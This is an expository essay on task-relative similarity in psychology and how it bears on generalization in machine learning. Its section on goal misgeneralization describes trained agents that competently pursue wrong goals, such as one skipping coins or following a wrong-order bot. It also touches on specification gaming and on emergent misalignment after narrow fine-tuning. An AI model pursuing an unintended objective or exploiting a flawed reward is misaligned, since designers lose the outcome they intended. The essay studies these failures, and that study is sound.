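# Task-relative similarity and how learned objectives generalize

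## What similarity is and why generalization depends on it

Similarity is the relation between things that are alike, and people rely on it to sort objects, recognise a new instance of something familiar, or guess how an unfamiliar thing will behave. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) count it among the most central theoretical ideas in psychology, used in accounts of learning, memory, categorization and reasoning. Similarity also matters in machine learning because a system that learns from examples has to generalize, which means producing answers for cases that were not among the examples. Its answers depend on which examples it treats as similar to the new case.

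How alike two things are depends on what the comparison is for. Someone packing a box will group an orange with a baseball rather than a pumpkin, since the orange and the baseball take up about the same room. A grocer stocking shelves will group the orange with the pumpkin rather than the baseball, because both are produce. The packer compares the objects by size and the grocer compares them by kind. The property or relation in which someone compares things is the *respect*. Similarity that changes with the goal, question or context is *task-relative similarity*, and the full pattern of which things a person or a model treats as more or less alike is a *similarity structure*.

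The example is adapted from *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and language models compared 46 roughly round objects. Of these, 25 are human-made and 21 are fruits or vegetables, and both groups cover about the same range of sizes. Knowing an object's kind is therefore almost no help in predicting its size, so an experimenter can tell whether kind or size guided a choice.

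Suppose someone learns a new fact about the orange and has to guess which of the other two objects shares it. The baseball is the better guess if the fact is that the orange rolls through a certain pipe, and the pumpkin is better if the fact is that the orange contains some newly discovered plant compound. People do reason this way. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of experiments, describes a study in which people were more willing to conclude that a fact about liver anatomy held for hawks after learning that it held for chickens than after learning that it held for tigers. When the fact was about feeding at night, the preference reversed, presumably because hawks and tigers both hunt. No single ranking of animals by similarity to hawks would produce both results.

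### Goodman's argument

From this kind of variability, the philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "similar" tells us next to nothing until we say in what respect. If sharing one property made two things similar, everything would be similar to everything, since any two things share some property. Requiring them to share *all* their properties would rule out every pair. The remaining option is to count shared properties and call two things more alike the more they share.

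Goodman answers the counting proposal by showing that every pair of things shares the same number of properties. He takes a property to be a class, the collection of things that have it. In a universe that contains only the orange, the baseball and the pumpkin, the orange and the baseball belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. Each of the other two pairs also shares exactly two classes. The counts are equal in larger universes too. In a universe of *n* things, a class that contains a given pair can include or exclude each of the other *n* − 2 things, so every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) classes. In an infinite universe, every pair shares infinitely many properties.

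Most of these classes correspond to unimportant properties, such as being either this orange or that baseball. Goodman considered counting only the important properties, or weighting each by its importance, but he objected that importance varies "with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Another example has three glasses, two of colourless liquid and one of bright red. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third after learning that the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye.

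Goodman also argued that once we specify the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" seems to add nothing. To call the orange and the baseball similar in being small enough for one hand is only to say that both are small enough for one hand. He concluded that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled".

Goodman's arithmetic is hard to fault if one accepts his view of properties. His dismissal of similarity is weaker, because a quantity that varies with context can still be useful if it varies regularly. In psychology, Medin and colleagues accept that things are similar only in some respect, but argue that the process of comparing two things determines the relevant respects systematically. Goodman is still right that anyone who explains a judgment or a prediction by similarity must say which respect they mean and why that respect applied rather than another.

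### From finite examples to new cases

Goodman made the same point about prediction. We expect the future to be like the past, and he was sure that it will be in some way, but the difficulty is to say which way.

For example, suppose a learner has seen inputs of 1, 2, and 3 give outputs of 1, 2, and 3. The rule *y* = *x* predicts that an input of 4 will give 4. But the rule *y* = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) fits the three points just as well for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at each of them. At *x* = 4 that rule predicts 4 + 6*c*, which can be any number. More data would rule out particular rules, but others would still fit, since an added term with one factor for each data point is zero at all of them. Most people find *y* = *x* the natural choice, but that preference comes from the learner, since the other rules fit the data equally well.

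The same is true of neural networks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes training as a search through a large family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on that data but give different outputs on new inputs. Which one the search finds depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on the network's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to favour some functions over others that fit equally well.

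Similarity is one way to describe such a bias. Suppose a sorting machine is trained to send oranges left and bowling balls right. The oranges are small fruits and the bowling balls are large and human-made, so the machine could get a perfect training score by comparing objects by either size or kind. If it compares by size, it will send a baseball left and a pumpkin right. If it compares by kind, it will send the baseball right and the pumpkin left.

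Goodman's problem arises here too. Similarity can explain generalization only if someone measures it separately from the generalization, preferably before the new case turns up. If the only evidence that the machine treats the baseball as similar to an orange is that the baseball went left, then the similarity doesn't explain why it went left.

### Representations, embeddings and kernels

Researchers can measure a model's *representation* of an input, which is the internal state that encodes the input. This state is usually a long list of numbers called *activations*. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an entire network's activation pattern in response to a stimulus. If the orange and the baseball produce nearly the same list, later stages of the computation receive little information that distinguishes them.

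An *embedding* represents items as points in a space, so that distance stands for dissimilarity. Researchers can make one from activations or from behaviour alone. Studdiford and colleagues asked many questions of the form "is the orange more like the baseball or the pumpkin?", and an algorithm arranged 46 points on a plane so that the distances matched the answers as well as possible. The method works equally for a person and a language model because it needs only their choices. The orange and the baseball should be close together on the plane when the instructions are to judge by size, and farther apart when they are to judge by kind. Psychological models often describe such a change through *attention weights*, which set how much each dimension counts in a comparison.

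A *kernel* is a function that gives a similarity score for any two inputs, and a learner can use the scores to predict new cases from old ones. The higher the score between a new case and an old one, the more the old answer counts. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) contains an unusually plain example, for comparing written descriptions of actions:

similarity(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *M* − |length(*a*₁) − length(*a*₂)|

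Here *M* is the length of the longest description. Under this kernel, a description of a rescue and a description of a theft are maximally similar if they have the same number of characters. A learner that used it was much worse at learning people's moral judgments than one whose kernel came from human similarity. When the reward depended on the length of the description instead, the length kernel was better for avoiding bad choices during learning. Whether a kernel is good therefore depends on the task, as Goodman would have expected.

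*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, share a similarity structure. Agreement in behaviour does not guarantee it. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same ordered list by quite different steps. Similarly, a model can give the same answer as a person on every training example while comparing the examples in a different respect. But if two systems respond differently to the same input, they must differ in their representations, in how they turn representations into outputs, or in both.

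The gap matters greatly for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a commercial version in which a firm cleans and uploads its own data, and the provider's system retrains a general model on them. Developers also fine-tune models on human feedback to shape how they behave. A few thousand examples then have to guide the model's behaviour in a far larger range of situations, and how it behaves in new ones depends on what it treats as similar to those examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can even produce broadly harmful behaviour, which is called *emergent misalignment*.

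### Wrong goals and lost competence

Systems can generalize goals as well as answers and labels. The *intended objective* is the goal the designers wanted training to produce. The *learned objective* is the goal that best fits the trained system's behaviour in new situations; Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioral objective. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues a learned objective that differs from the intended one. In the paper's best-known example, a video-game agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end, often skipping the coin.

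A system can fail in a new situation because it can no longer do anything useful, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which moves through a simulated 3D world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. The order changes from one episode to the next. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of competence. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the bot and lost reward as it went. It was following a partner, while the designers wanted it to find the right order.

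The reward in this case was correct throughout. That separates goal misgeneralization from *specification gaming*, in which the designers write a flawed reward and the system exploits the flaw.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In the sphere world, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the one that followed the wrong bot ended well below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans using a learned model that predicts the effects of its actions and another that estimates how much reward the outcome will bring. If the reward estimates are systematically off, better predictions, which would normally help, make the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

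The two standard definitions draw the line between goals and competence in different places. Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory τ, a record of what the agent did in the new environment, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*. The probability of the trajectory is then an average over possible reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand:

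P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | *R*) · P(*R*)

Under the other explanation, the system is a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing, and averaging over devices in the same way gives P(τ | device). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average but the agent's reward is low. The goals that best fit the behaviour then follow from Bayes' rule, since P(*R* | τ) is proportional to P(τ | *R*) · P(*R*). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition makes goal-directedness precise but doesn't specify how low a reward has to be to count as low.

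Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without rewards, and they added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that the system could do the task well after only a little tuning, relative to what learning the task from scratch would take. Before that tuning, its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

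The added condition changes how the sorting machine's error is classified. Suppose the designers meant it to sort by kind, and it puts the baseball with the oranges. If its camera cannot distinguish leather from peel, a small amount of tuning will not make it sort by kind, and Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of competence. If the camera can distinguish them and the machine still sorts by size, they would call it goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues could count both cases as goal misgeneralization, so long as the sorting looks purposeful and earns little reward. The stricter definition is more useful for studying similarity because it separates a model that does not represent the relevant respect from one that represents it but relies on another.

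Neither definition mentions similarity, so the idea that mismatched similarity causes goals to generalize wrongly is a hypothesis that needs separate evidence. Designers rely on human judgments of similarity when they expect a goal to carry over to new cases. Testing the hypothesis therefore starts with how people judge similarity and how their judgments change with the task. The next step is to test whether models show the same pattern, including the changes between tasks. The last and hardest step is to find out whether a mismatch measured in advance predicts which wrong goal a system will pursue, or whether it only redescribes the failure afterwards.

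## How goals and context change people's similarity judgments

Psychologists have often modelled similarity with embeddings, which represent items as points in a space, with more similar items closer together. Experimenters can test these models because distances obey rules. The distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a* (symmetry), and a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third (the triangle inequality). Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgments violate symmetry and give little support to the triangle inequality.

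Tversky tested whether similarity judgments are symmetric by giving Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. He first asked 69 students which way round they would word each comparison. For every pair, most of them put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. This could be just a habit of speech, so two more groups of 77 rated how similar the first country was to the second, with the two groups seeing each pair in opposite orders. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

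The asymmetry also appeared when people weren't asked about similarity. Thirty-two people saw two letters flash up one after the other and pressed a key to say whether they were identical. One letter was the standard, which they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, but 12.4% when the standard was part of the other letter.

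The case against the triangle inequality is an example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba was similar to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky admitted that this falls short of a refutation. We mainly learn from ratings which pairs are closer than others, and adding one large constant to every distance makes any set of distances obey the inequality without changing their order. The example is more useful for showing how the basis of comparison can change. Jamaica and Cuba are close in geography, while Cuba and Russia were close in politics, and a single fixed map can't represent that change.

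### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative treats each item as a set of features. If *A* is the set of features of item *a*, and *B* the set for item *b*, then the similarity of *a* to *b* is

S(*a*, *b*) = θ f(*A* ∩ *B*) − α f(*A* − *B*) − β f(*B* − *A*)

Here *A* ∩ *B* contains the features that both items have, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much each set counts. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it, which is why Tversky called this the *contrast model*.

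The orange, the baseball and the pumpkin make a small worked case. Give each object one feature for size and one for kind: the orange is hand-sized and produce, the baseball is hand-sized and human-made, and the pumpkin is large and produce. Let θ = 1 and α = β = ½. For someone packing a box, suppose a size feature has a salience of 3 and a kind feature a salience of 1. Then

S(orange, baseball) = 3 − ½·1 − ½·1 = 2

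S(orange, pumpkin) = 1 − ½·3 − ½·3 = −2

Swapping the two saliences for the grocer also swaps the scores, even though the objects' features stay the same. A change of task is a change in f. Tversky describes it the same way, with the example that someone judging the political similarity of two countries gives weight to political features and little or none to others.

Similarity judgments can be asymmetric when the other two weights, α and β, differ. Tversky supposed that when people judge how similar *a* is to *b*, they focus on *a* and give its distinctive features more weight, so α is larger than β. For example, if a student knows three things that are true of both North Korea and China, one that is true only of North Korea and four that are true only of China, and all are equally salient, then with θ = 1, α = ½ and β = ¼, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − ½ − 1 = 1.5, and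 the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2 − ¼ = 0.75. The first is higher because the larger weight applies to North Korea's one distinctive feature rather than China's four.

The model also allows one pair of things to be both more similar and more different than another pair. This happens if people attend more to shared features when they look for similarity and more to distinctive features when they look for difference. Tversky built 20 sets, each containing a pair of well-known countries and a pair of less familiar ones. One group of 30 students picked the more similar pair in each set, and another group of 30 picked the more different pair. In one set, 67% of the first group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70% of the second group chose them as the more different pair. If picking the more different pair were simply the reverse of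 picking the more similar one, the two percentages for any pair would add up to 100. For the well-known pairs, the sum averaged 113.5 across the 20 sets.

Asking people how different things are, instead of how similar, can change which respects count in their judgments, though the effect is modest and depends on the material. When Tversky collected separate ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −0.98. Medin and colleagues report weaker correlations, −0.67 and −0.70, for sets of figures in which some options shared a feature with a standard figure and others shared a relation between their parts.

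Tversky also tested the model with features measured separately, which matters because a model with this many adjustable weights could fit a great deal after the fact. Forty students listed the features of 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, and 48 others rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. Counts of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When he weighted each feature by how many people had mentioned it, without using the similarity ratings to set the weights, the correlation rose to 0.87, which is about three quarters of the variance.

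### What else is on the list

In Tversky's account, a feature's salience has a stable part and a part that depends on the set of items being considered. The stable part covers things like how bright a light is or how often people meet an item. The other part is *diagnostic value*, or how useful the feature is for sorting the set into groups. The feature "real" has no diagnostic value in a set of actual animals, since they all have it. If the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid, the feature becomes useful, so the actual animals should seem more alike than before.

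To test this, Tversky changed one item in a set and checked whether people judged the others differently. In one experiment, people saw a face with a neutral expression and picked the most similar of three others. Two of the three stayed the same, one frowning and one smiling. When the third face was also smiling, 44% chose the original frowning face and 42% the original smiling face. When the third face was frowning, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% the original smiling face. A similar shift occurred when people were asked which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The natural division was political with Poland in the set, which grouped Austria with Sweden, and geographical with Norway in the set, which grouped Austria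 with Hungary.

Vote splitting can explain part of this. Someone who thinks Austria resembles the Nordic countries has two to choose from when Norway is on the list, so Sweden is bound to lose votes. Sweden and Norway together took 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the other list. That leaves a shift of nine percentage points, or about three people in a group of 35. Vote splitting cannot explain the result for the faces, because the two frowning faces together took 20%, down from 44% for the single frowning face. Tversky also found the effect when people ranked all the options, and vote splitting cannot explain that either, since it doesn't change the order in which someone ranks any two options.

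The Austria example showed an unusually large effect. Across all 20 pairs of sets, changing the third country moved choices by an average of 9 percentage points, which is a reliable effect but much smaller than the two changes of 35 and 24 points in the Austria example.

Still, this design provides the separate measurement needed for an explanation based on similarity. Other students had already sorted the same sets of four countries into two pairs. When the set included Poland, 60% paired Austria with Sweden, and when it included Norway, 96% paired Austria with Hungary. Tversky used these pairings to predict another group's similarity choices.

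Context can also affect similarity judgments through items that are not competing answers. Tversky had people rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. The average rating was higher when the list mixed European pairs with American ones than when every pair came from the same continent, because being European doesn't distinguish any pair in an all-European list. The previous question can also matter. In *Context Effects on Human Judgments of Similarity*, Barak, Kong-Johnson and Goldberg (2019) found that people recruited online judged two words to be more similar if the judgment just before had brought a relevant relationship to mind.

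### Goals and knowledge

In these experiments, nobody told the participants what the comparison was for. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave people a context in an experiment published in 1982. As Medin and colleagues describe it, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the context was pets than when there was no context. The usual explanation is that the context brings certain properties to mind, and items that share those properties then seem more alike. Later work found that context raised similarity ratings only when people did not also have to report on their own thinking, and only for items fairly typical of the category.

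People can also build a whole category around a goal. Children, pets and family heirlooms have little else in common, but they are all things to save from a burning house. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied such groupings, including things to sell at a garage sale. Ordinary categories such as fruit or furniture reflect properties that tend to occur together, as feathers and wings do, whereas ad hoc categories cut across these correlations. Barsalou also found that ad hoc categories were much less established in memory than ordinary ones. So people can regroup things to suit a purpose, but they start from groupings they already know well.

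Words can also set the purpose of a comparison, even for young children. In a study that Medin and colleagues cite, an experimenter pointed to an object and asked young children to find either "another one" or "another wug". The made-up noun made them more likely to choose by shape and less likely to choose by size or texture. By the age of three, children apparently treat shape as the relevant similarity when someone names an object.

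Knowledge changes the respects in which people can compare things. The best-known evidence is Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. Novices mostly sorted the problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by the underlying physical principles. *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates the difference with three problems based on the ones in that study. Two of them look alike, and a novice would group them together. An expert would pair one of them with a problem that looks quite different, because both are solved using the conservation of energy. The novice may have the same goal as the expert, to group problems by how to solve them, but not see what the solutions have in common.

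The contrast between experts and novices is less clear than the findings of Chi and colleagues suggest. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh asked three introductory classes to sort problems by similarity of solution. The set included some of the problems Chi and colleagues had used, but the reported findings contrasted with theirs. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two mechanics problems would be solved in similar ways. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but surface similarity still clearly hurt their performance.

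### Size and kind in the round objects

Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues (2024) used the 46 round objects in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control* to test how much a dimension still affects people's judgments when it is irrelevant to the task. Before running the experiment, they made a prediction using a neural network they had trained, as a model of human memory, to give the properties of 350 things under 36 different tasks. One layer combined information about the item with information about the task. When the task was to say whether something was big or small, that layer arranged the items mainly by size, but items of similar size still clustered by category. When the task was to name the category, the layer arranged them mainly by category but kept some information about size. The task stretched the space along the relevant dimension without flattening the others, much as attention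 weights do in older psychological models. If human memory works the same way, people should show traces of the dimension they have been told to ignore.

On each trial of the online experiment, a participant saw the name of one object and chose which of two others was more similar to it. One group judged similarity in size and the other judged which was "a more similar kind of thing". For example, when asked whether an apple or a golf ball is more similar to a softball, the first group should pick the apple and the second the golf ball. After the researchers dropped seven people who answered too fast to have been paying attention, 36 remained in each group. They made 3,580 judgments of size and 3,590 of kind. The researchers turned each group's choices into a two-dimensional map, found the direction in which the objects were most spread out, and checked how well an object's position along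 it predicted its true diameter and its kind.

| Instruction | Correlation with true size | Accuracy in separating produce from human-made objects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by size | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Judge by kind | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The accuracy figure is the chance that a randomly chosen fruit or vegetable and a randomly chosen human-made object fall in the right order along the line, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The instruction had a large effect, but the off-task dimension still affected both groups' judgments by far more than chance would produce. People comparing sizes still tended to keep produce apart from human-made objects, and people comparing kinds still put things of similar size near each other.

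This could happen in at least three ways. Kind may slightly influence each person's sense of size, as the network suggests. People may instead judge by size alone when the answer is clear, and use kind only when both options are about equally close in size to the first object. Or a few people in each group may have sometimes ignored the instruction. The maps pool the judgments of 36 people over easy and hard trials, so they can't show which explanation is right. In any case, the pooled human pattern is a blend of size and kind, and a system that compared the objects purely by size would differ from it. This matters for the later comparison with language models, which Studdiford and colleagues tested on the same objects.

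### Does the comparison choose its own respects?

This flexibility seems to support Goodman, who compared similarity to a chameleon. Medin and colleagues liken it instead to two chameleons yoked together, because each item limits how the other can appear. A pair may therefore behave in a more orderly way than either item would alone. In their view, people compare two things by looking for a way to line them up, and this search determines which properties count.

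Their first experiment used drawings that could be read in two ways. One was a comb-like figure with a bump at the end that could be seen as a fourth prong or as part of the base. Twenty-four students listed similarities and differences between each ambiguous figure and a second figure. The comb's partner clearly had either three prongs or four. Across the group, an average of 15.75 descriptions per ambiguous figure fitted the reading suggested by its partner, and 4.86 fitted the opposite reading. The bias persisted when students were listing *differences*. For example, they might say that one figure had a warped fourth prong, which assumes that it has four. When the figures were unambiguous, and so had only one reading, the pattern reversed and people mostly mentioned features that set the two apart.

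The second experiment used words to test whether the direction of a comparison matters. Thirty-six students rated the similarity of 17 pairs and listed what the two things had in common. They were more likely to mention that dogs and cows both live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Most of the 2,103 features fit neither item better than the other. Among those that both judges agreed fit one item better, 368 fit the second item in the question and 312 fit the first. This 54% to 46% split shows a real but slight bias toward the second item, even though the instructions had told students to consider that item before they began.

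In the third experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words presented either in separate pairs or in threes. Black and white scored 2.2 out of 9 when they appeared alone. The score rose to 4.0 when students also had to compare black with red, presumably because red made them notice that black and white are both colours without hue. Across eight such sets, scores rose by a full point for opposites and by 0.3 for ordinary members of the same category. When metaphorical pairs such as skin and bark appeared beside a literal comparison such as skin and hair, the average for the metaphorical pairs hardly moved, from 4.4 to 4.5, while the average for the literal pairs rose from 5.0 to 5.8. Medin and colleagues had predicted that the metaphorical pairs would score lower, and they say they did not expect this exact pattern.

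People also look for a good alignment when they compare whole scenes. In one picture a woman receives something, and in another a woman gives something to a squirrel. People were asked what in the second picture goes with the first woman. They could choose the other woman, who looks like her, or the squirrel, which plays the same role. Markman and Gentner, whose study Medin and colleagues describe, found that people chose the squirrel far more often if they had first rated how similar the scenes were, because rating the similarity had made them line up the roles. Related experiments are hard to reconcile with the contrast model, which assumes that each feature contributes to similarity independently of the others. When people compared simple shapes, an extra match in shape or shading counted for more if the figures already matched in such features, and an extra match in relations counted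 for more if they already matched in relations.

These results answer one version of Goodman's complaint, that similarity is too unstable for science to use. Similarity changes with the item compared against, the direction of the comparison and the alternatives, but these changes often follow a pattern. The results explain less well where respects, the properties on which people compare things, come from. In the pets study and the round-objects experiment, a context or an instruction supplied the respect, and comparing the two objects would not have supplied it. Medin and colleagues concede that goals, theories and beliefs provide the explanation to the extent that they determine similarity. They also had no general model to predict which respects people would use for two new items, and the surprise over the metaphors shows why that matters.

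Medin and colleagues have a better answer to Goodman's other charge, that the word "similar" becomes redundant once we name the respect. People usually compare things in many respects at once, and naming them doesn't tell us how they combine. A vague claim of similarity can also be useful because it is vague. If someone hears that quaggas are similar to zebras, they will probably guess that quaggas have hooves, and may be less sure about stripes. Medin and colleagues offer this as an intuition, without data, but it is hard to see how the sentence could support any guess if it meant nothing until someone named the respect.

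People also agree about similarity when nobody tells them in what respect to compare things. In the remote triad task, participants see three words chosen at random and pick the two that are most closely related. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* reports that people agree on which pair to choose, even though most of the possible pairs have very little to do with each other. Goodman's argument would suggest that answers should vary widely in such cases, and the paper takes the agreement as evidence against the view that similarity is unconstrained.

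Giallanza and colleagues got a similar result with a wider mix of comparisons. Thirty people judged 234 triplets for similarity in meaning. Some were easy, such as whether a python is more like a frog or a flute, and in others both options were far in meaning from the first word. On average, a participant agreed with the majority about 75% of the time. If all 30 had guessed at random, the figure would have been about 57%, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. Agreement was substantial but far from complete, even with the easy triplets included.

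Goodman could accept these findings. He denied that logic determines which respects matter, but people with similar senses, needs and upbringings might well settle on the same ones without being told. The remote triads also test relatedness, which is looser than similarity, since a dog and a leash are closely related but hardly alike. Still, the agreement shows that people share a default way of comparing things when the task gives them little guidance. Anyone who leaves the respect unstated, as people usually do when they teach by example, relies on the learner having the same default.

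## How people use similarity to generalize to new cases

A learner who compares things in the right respect still has to decide how far to generalize. Suppose a doctor measures a hormone on a scale from 0 to 100 and finds a level of 60 in one healthy patient. A level of 65 is closer to 60 than 80 is, but the doctor can't work out from that ranking how confident to be that either level is healthy.

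### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law that connects similarity to generalization. When people or animals learn something about one item, their tendency to extend it to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance *d* between the two in psychological space:

g(*d*) = e^(−*kd*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply generalization declines. Each step of the same length cuts generalization by the same proportion, so if one step halves it, two steps leave a quarter and three leave an eighth.

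Researchers usually measure psychological distance with an embedding, which they make from people's responses by multidimensional scaling. Although this may seem circular because the same responses supply both the distances and the generalization curve, Shepard's version of the method assumed only that generalization declines with distance, not what shape the decline takes. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* relied less on fitting because it took its scales from theory. The bees' generalization followed the law both for distance from a landmark and for direction to it.

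Shepard also gave a reason to expect the law. In a passage quoted in *Concept Formation*, he argued that an object important to an animal's survival always belongs to some natural kind, and that the kind corresponds to a region of the animal's psychological space, which he called the *consequential region*. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan derive the exponential curve by assuming that the learner knows the region includes the example but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape.

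Suppose the healthy levels in the doctor's problem form an interval of length *s* that includes 60, with every such position equally likely. The chance that the interval also includes a level *d* units from 60 is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. If the doctor thinks lengths of 10, 20 and 40 are equally likely, the average chance is 0.42 for a level 10 units away, 0.17 at 20 units and 0.08 at 30. The curve drops steeply and then flattens because only the longest intervals extend far from the example.

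Averaging over those three lengths gives only a roughly exponential curve. If the doctor's beliefs about length follow the density μ²*s*e^(−μ*s*), the average is exactly e^(−μ*d*). Shepard showed that other beliefs about size produce much the same shape, so he expected the law to hold for very different creatures. If a young robin has eaten one good worm and has to judge others by their colour, it faces the same problem as the doctor.

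### Attention weights

Shepard's argument starts from a space that the learner already has. It doesn't explain how an orange can be near a baseball for one task and near a pumpkin for another. Robert Nosofsky's model of categorization, published in 1986, keeps the exponential curve but lets the dimensions of the space stretch and shrink:

similarity(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* · *d*)

*d* = *w*₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *y*₂|

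The attention weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, so more attention to one dimension means less to the other. The constant *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Adding up the differences in this way gives a *city-block* distance, like the length of a walk along a street grid.

Suppose the orange and the baseball both have a size of 0.2, and the pumpkin has a size of 0.8. Kind is 0 for plants and 1 for human-made things, and *c* = 3. With equal weights, the orange and the baseball are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 apart, so their similarity is e^(−1.5), or 0.22. The orange and the pumpkin are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 apart, so their similarity is e^(−0.9), or 0.41. Someone packing a box would put more weight on size, which could make the orange more similar to the baseball than to the pumpkin.

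| Weight on size | Weight on kind | Orange and baseball | Orange and pumpkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the pumpkin and the baseball are equally similar to the orange when the weight on size is 0.625. The pumpkin is more similar at lower weights, and the baseball is more similar at higher ones.

In the model, people remember the examples they have seen and compare a new item with all of them. The probability of choosing a category is the new item's total similarity to the examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to all the examples. Suppose someone has learned that an orange goes left and a bowling ball goes right, and the bowling ball is as big as the pumpkin. With equal weights, the probability that they send a baseball left is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.41), or 0.35. With a weight of 0.9 on size, it is 0.79. As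 with the sorting machine, the two examples don't determine which weights to use.

Other sets of examples do favour particular weights, and Nosofsky proposed that people shift their attention towards the dimensions that help them sort correctly. In 1961, Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment that shows why a model should include this shift. People learned to sort eight figures, which differed in shape, colour and size, into two groups of four. One grouping put black triangles and white squares together, whatever their size. Another put together all the figures with at least two of three features, such as large, black and square. Figures in the same group have more in common under the second grouping, yet people found the first easier to learn.

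A model with fixed, equal weights predicts the opposite. If each mismatched dimension multiplies similarity by one fifth, the choice rule predicts average accuracy of 72% for the first grouping and 79% for the second. When the learner shifts all the attention on size to shape and colour, predicted accuracy on the first grouping rises to 85%.

In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used the errors people made when identifying 16 stimuli to map how similar the stimuli were. He then used the map to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorization tasks. The map was a separate measure of similarity because it came from another task, but the predictions were accurate only if he assumed that attention changed the similarities from one category structure to the next.

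### Averaging over possible rules

In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's argument to learners who see several examples, and to properties that don't correspond to a region of any space. Their learner considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a possible answer to the question of which things have the property. The probability that a new item *y* has the property, after an example *x*, is the total probability of the hypotheses that include *y*:

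P(*y* has it | *x*) = Σ P(*h* | *x*), summed over every *h* that includes *y*

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* given an example *x*, P(*h* | *x*), is proportional to P(*x* | *h*) · P(*h*). The prior P(*h*) is how plausible the hypothesis was before the example was seen.

Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses about a new fact concerning the orange: it holds for all hand-sized things, or it holds for all produce. Suppose also that the two sets are the same size. If the fact is that the orange rolls through a certain pipe, the learner might give the first hypothesis a prior of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The baseball then has a 0.8 chance of sharing the fact, and the pumpkin has a 0.2 chance. If the fact is that the orange contains a newly discovered plant compound, the priors would be reversed. Changing the task changes the priors here, whereas in Nosofsky's model it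 changes the weights.

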